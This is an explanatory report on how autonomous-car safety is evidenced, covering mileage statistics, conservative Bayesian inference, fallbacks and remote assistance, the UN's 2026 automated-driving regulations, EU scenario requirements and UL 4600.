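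Such a fallback could make the evidence much easier to collect. Suppose it prevents a crash in at least 99 of every 100 events of a new type. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 such events without a crash, which means driving 7.5 million km if one occurs every 25,000 km. In practice the distance would be longer, because new types become rarer as the library grows. If the remaining crashes are as deadly as human drivers' reported crashes, about one in 170 will kill someone. The car would then cause one death in a new situation about every 425 million km, roughly a third of the rate at which human drivers cause deaths in all situations.

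A test fleet could cover that distance, but operators would often take over, and engineers would then have to simulate what would have happened without the takeover. The figure of one in 170 is also doubtful, because the situations in which a fallback fails may be unusually dangerous. The Waymo car that was swept into a creek may have had only water in front of it. In the Cruise accident, the car dragged a woman along the road during a manoeuvre meant to make things safer. Koopman and Widen (2024) add that a car may block emergency vehicles if it stops when it cannot handle a situation, which can cause harm without a crash.

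Driverless fleets also use remote staff as a fallback. In his newer essay, Koopman argues that this works only if the car can detect when it needs help, and that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The staff may also need tens of seconds or more to understand the situation. So the car has to detect that a situation is abnormal, even if it does not have to identify the hazard.

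### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers always have some reason to think a car is safe before they test it on the road, and it seems wasteful to ignore that reason when counting miles. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that reason with the mileage. An assessor states how confident they were before the road test that the car meets a certain goal. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with that statement leaves the least confidence after the test.

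Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through an example with Kalra and Paddock's figures. The human death rate is *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the developer's goal is *ε* = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times lower. Before the road test, the assessor has confidence *θ* = 0.9 that the car meets the goal. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is very nearly

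*θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)).

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*).

With *θ* = 0.9, the distance is about 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock calculated. Other starting points lead to very different distances.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
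|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the assessor had all the required confidence before the car drove a mile. Strigini, who helped develop the method, acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that the result depends heavily on the confidence the assessor starts with. In 1993, he and Bev Littlewood made a similar point about airliners, that flying them before certification added almost nothing to assessors' existing confidence that they would meet a target of one accident in a billion hours.

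Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, or verification of simple safety subsystems like Koopman's checker. But the death rate includes deaths in unforeseen situations. If the car meets a new type of event every 25,000 km, it can be a hundred times safer than human drivers only if fewer than about 1 in 590,000 of those events are fatal. Passing known scenarios cannot justify 90% confidence that the proportion is that low. The assessor has to justify generalising from known situations to unforeseen ones before the calculation begins, and can then use the method to work out how many miles of road testing that judgement replaces.

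With the same 90% prior confidence, a single death during the test would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the least favourable case, a car that met the goal would be almost perfect, so a death would be very strong evidence that this car did not meet it.

A software update can also require many more miles of driving. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to drive about another 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version's total.

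Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. It shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

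### Enough for a small release

Passing known scenarios justifies confidence about similar situations if the software behaves consistently, but it does not by itself justify confidence about unforeseen ones. With a good log of new events and a tested fallback, a developer can defend the narrower claim that a small fleet in the same traffic is unlikely to kill anyone soon in an unforeseen situation.

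In the running example, a fleet that drives another million kilometres will meet about 40 new types of event. If 1% of these lead to a crash and one crash in 170 is fatal, the expected number of deaths is about 0.002. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, the risk of a death is only about 2%.

If new types keep arriving at the same rate, the same assumptions predict about 2.4 deaths over a billion kilometres, compared with 6.8 for human drivers. If that prediction were too low by a factor of ten, there would be 24 deaths, far more than human drivers would cause. The evidence is therefore strong enough for the small release but too weak for the large one. Salako and Muhammad describe how Bishop and colleagues build on this difference with a staged release, in which each stretch of safe driving supports a prediction about the next.

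## What do regulators accept in place of miles?

Under the new UN rules and the EU's existing ones, regulators accept a documented argument that the car is safe, backed by results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer doesn't have to establish a death rate by driving, but it must keep checking the safety argument after release. The EU also lists situations that every approved car must handle if they can occur within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in.

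### The two UN instruments

The UN adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions with a shared technical basis, because countries regulate cars differently.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a version for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes this version as a non-binding template, leaving each country to decide whether and how to adopt it.

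Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the Regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the wait after the June vote at roughly one month, which cannot be right for this Regulation.

### What the manufacturer has to show

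The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from the car's design to its retirement. The authority audits this system. The manufacturer also submits a safety case, whose overall claim is that the automated driving system (ADS) is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

That is a higher standard than the average driver, but it is harder to check without a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal for the official guidance, under which it would be up to the manufacturer to explain how it has applied the standard. The manufacturer could compare the car with a model of a driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, or assess the car's behaviour directly.

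The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real roads. A late amendment to the global version, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A toolchain is the simulator and the sensor models, traffic models and other software connected to it. The requirement gives an assessor grounds to object if, for instance, a manufacturer supports a claim about perception with a simulator that it validated only for planning.

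After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report significant safety events. The European Commission has been testing possible warning signs of a crash on recordings of human driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means that, given one of each, it would identify the crash about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures could reveal a car that follows too closely, but probably not one that occasionally fails to see a pedestrian.

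### Coverage without a set figure

Neither UN text sets a minimum number of test miles or a minimum coverage percentage. Regulation No. 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires the manufacturer to describe how it identified and generated scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the car's equipment. The manufacturer must then explain how it chose which scenarios to test, and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that coverage of the ODD was reasonable.

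The assessor considers the combined coverage of the simulated, track and road tests, so a manufacturer can fill a gap in one with evidence from another. The tests must also include conditions at and beyond the edge of the ODD, where the car should detect that it can't continue normally.

Letting manufacturers choose the coverage measure makes some sense, because a motorway truck and a city robotaxi need different categories. But finer categories lower the coverage figure, so two manufacturers could report the same percentage for very different amounts of testing. An assessor therefore has to judge the categories before interpreting the percentage.

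The Regulation rules out a safety case that rests on a mileage total alone, but road tests are one of the three kinds of evidence it requires. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, therefore overstates the change when it says that miles driven are not evidence under the Regulation.

The rules require coverage only of situations that are reasonably foreseeable. For the rest, they rely on random variation in tests to reveal some of them, on a safe fallback when the car can't cope, and on reports from cars in service. Most of the hazards behind the driverless fleets' well-known failures, such as floods and roadworks, were foreseeable, so this limit excludes less than it might seem to.

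Even what counts as foreseeable is not fully settled. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The experts replied that an annex already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects.

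### The assessor's own tests

An assessor can also run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's results. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the assessor choose scenarios based on the car's design, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. The tests could take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and some could be simulated.

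A simulated confirmatory test can expose a badly chosen set of scenarios. But if it uses the manufacturer's own toolchain, it will repeat any error in that toolchain. For example, only a physical test would reveal that the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones.

SAE, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, proposed wording that would let assessors point out scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. Assessors could also vary the starting conditions to check whether the submitted results were representative. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the extra tests would follow protocols agreed with the manufacturer. Agreeing on protocols is fair to the manufacturer, but an assessor who wants to know how a car handles unfamiliar cases should keep some test cases secret until the test.

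The guidance document is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN working group has submitted it for possible adoption in March 2027. The Regulation is due to take effect about two months earlier, so assessors may receive their first applications before the guidance is agreed.

### The EU's list of situations

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, combine a safety case with a minimum set of scenarios, several of which have specific limits. The manufacturer may depart from the listed parameters if it documents its assumptions, shows that the car is still free of unreasonable risk and supports this with data from cars in service.

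| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, with no cut-in beforehand | Avoid a collision |
| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |
| Another vehicle cuts in | Avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a calculated limit |

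The limit for cut-ins is

*T* = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2,

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* the strongest braking the car is expected to use, *ρ* its reaction time and *τ* the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car whose passengers are seated and belted, the European Commission sets *β* at 6 metres per second squared, *ρ* at 0.1 seconds and *τ* at 0.3 seconds. The rule applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

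Hungar's cut-in has a gap of 9 metres and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 2.25 seconds. This is above the limit of 0.58 seconds, so the car must avoid the crash. At the extreme end of his ranges, with a gap of 1 metre and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 0.2 seconds. This is below the limit of 0.67 seconds, so the car isn't required to avoid the crash.

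This test is demanding because no person reacts in a tenth of a second. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. A driver who took one second to react would have to brake at about 13 metres per second squared, which is harder than an ordinary car can brake.

Manufacturers must generate further scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and they shouldn't limit the parameters to values already in databases. If the car depends on remote staff or equipment, the scenarios must also include failures there. A manufacturer who followed this requirement closely would have simulated something like the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut.

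Another, less reassuring provision requires the car to aim to stop after a crash and then carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", coming to rest in the safest possible place. The Cruise robotaxi was attempting something very similar when it dragged a pedestrian along the road. Britain has since listed open questions about such manoeuvres for the UN group to settle.

### Simulators and the target of one death in ten million hours

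EU authorities must also assess whether the manufacturer's simulation toolchain is credible. They consider what it can do, how closely it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using it are competent, and whether it suits the intended use. The application includes a simulation handbook and a statement of how uncertain the results are. Manufacturers therefore have to disclose model errors that a small standard error can hide, but they can disclose only the errors they have found.

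The EU rules contain one figure for overall safety. A footnote suggests that manufacturers could consider a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, when they bring a system to market. The figure comes from EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At 25 miles per hour, it equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

Road testing alone could not show that a new car meets this figure. By the rule of three, the test would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. But the figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. EU law treats the remaining risk as acceptable for release once the authority is satisfied with the documents, the audit and its own spot checks. The manufacturer stays responsible for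 the car's safety.

Until 2026 the EU also limited the damage a mistaken approval could do by capping registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year. If that many cars ran around the clock, they would log about 13 million hours a year and, at the indicative rate, cause about one death. A type ten times as dangerous would cause about 13.

In March 2026 the EU began to lift the cap, first for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits them to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid colliding with anything in or entering their path. Testers place an object on ramps, behind curves and in parking spaces to see whether the car stops.

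The approval authority sets the pass marks, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A car could therefore pass without anyone checking whether it stops for a smaller child. However, the EU's general rules do call for special attention to children and prams in car parks, and a careful authority would insist on a suitably small dummy.

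### The United States, China and UL 4600

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems. It is a party to the agreement behind the proposed global rule, so it is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In January, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation.

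Meanwhile, the agency is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, remote assistance, roadworks and behaviour after a crash, all of which have caused trouble for American robotaxis.

China is preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft. Its representative told the UN working group in January that the regulation would contain additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

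American developers can also follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that the standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman was its principal author. The developer writes a safety case and works through long checklists of hazards and common mistakes, either dealing with each relevant item or justifying its omission. Besides driving, the lists cover maintenance, software tools and the people around the car. An independent assessor then reviews the safety case.

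UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving and no minimum mileage, but it does require measurements that can show, after release, that part of the safety case was wrong. For example, if the safety case assumes that the car will meet a new type of event only once every 25,000 km, the developer can count how often the fleet actually meets one. This requirement is valuable because an argument that data can't contradict is a poor basis for approval.

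### Safety cases against fixed tests

Supporters of safety cases argue that no fixed set of tests can represent an open road and that manufacturers will design their cars to pass whichever tests are chosen. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. France's DGITM says that its own scenario lists cannot represent an open road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the UN drafting group, explained that the group's rules therefore depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

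Critics such as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people who write them look for reasons to believe the system is safe. The British military had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the job as paperwork.

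Checking compliance with the UN rules could be hard. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It asked whether the assessment section should be aligned, simplified or removed. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

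The EU's combination of fixed tests and a safety case seems better than either method alone. The fixed tests set a minimum standard that any assessor can check and that a manufacturer can't avoid by writing a persuasive document, while the safety case covers the many situations that a short list of tests leaves out. The UN rules would be stronger with a similar minimum standard and with physical tests that the assessor chooses after the manufacturer has predicted the results, as Euro NCAP does for emergency braking.

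The need for such tests is likely to grow. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensor data to deciding how to drive. Their makers can explain less about why a car made a decision, and investigators may struggle to reproduce that decision after a crash. A safety case for such a car can include little about how the design prevents a given mistake, so it has to rely more on test results.
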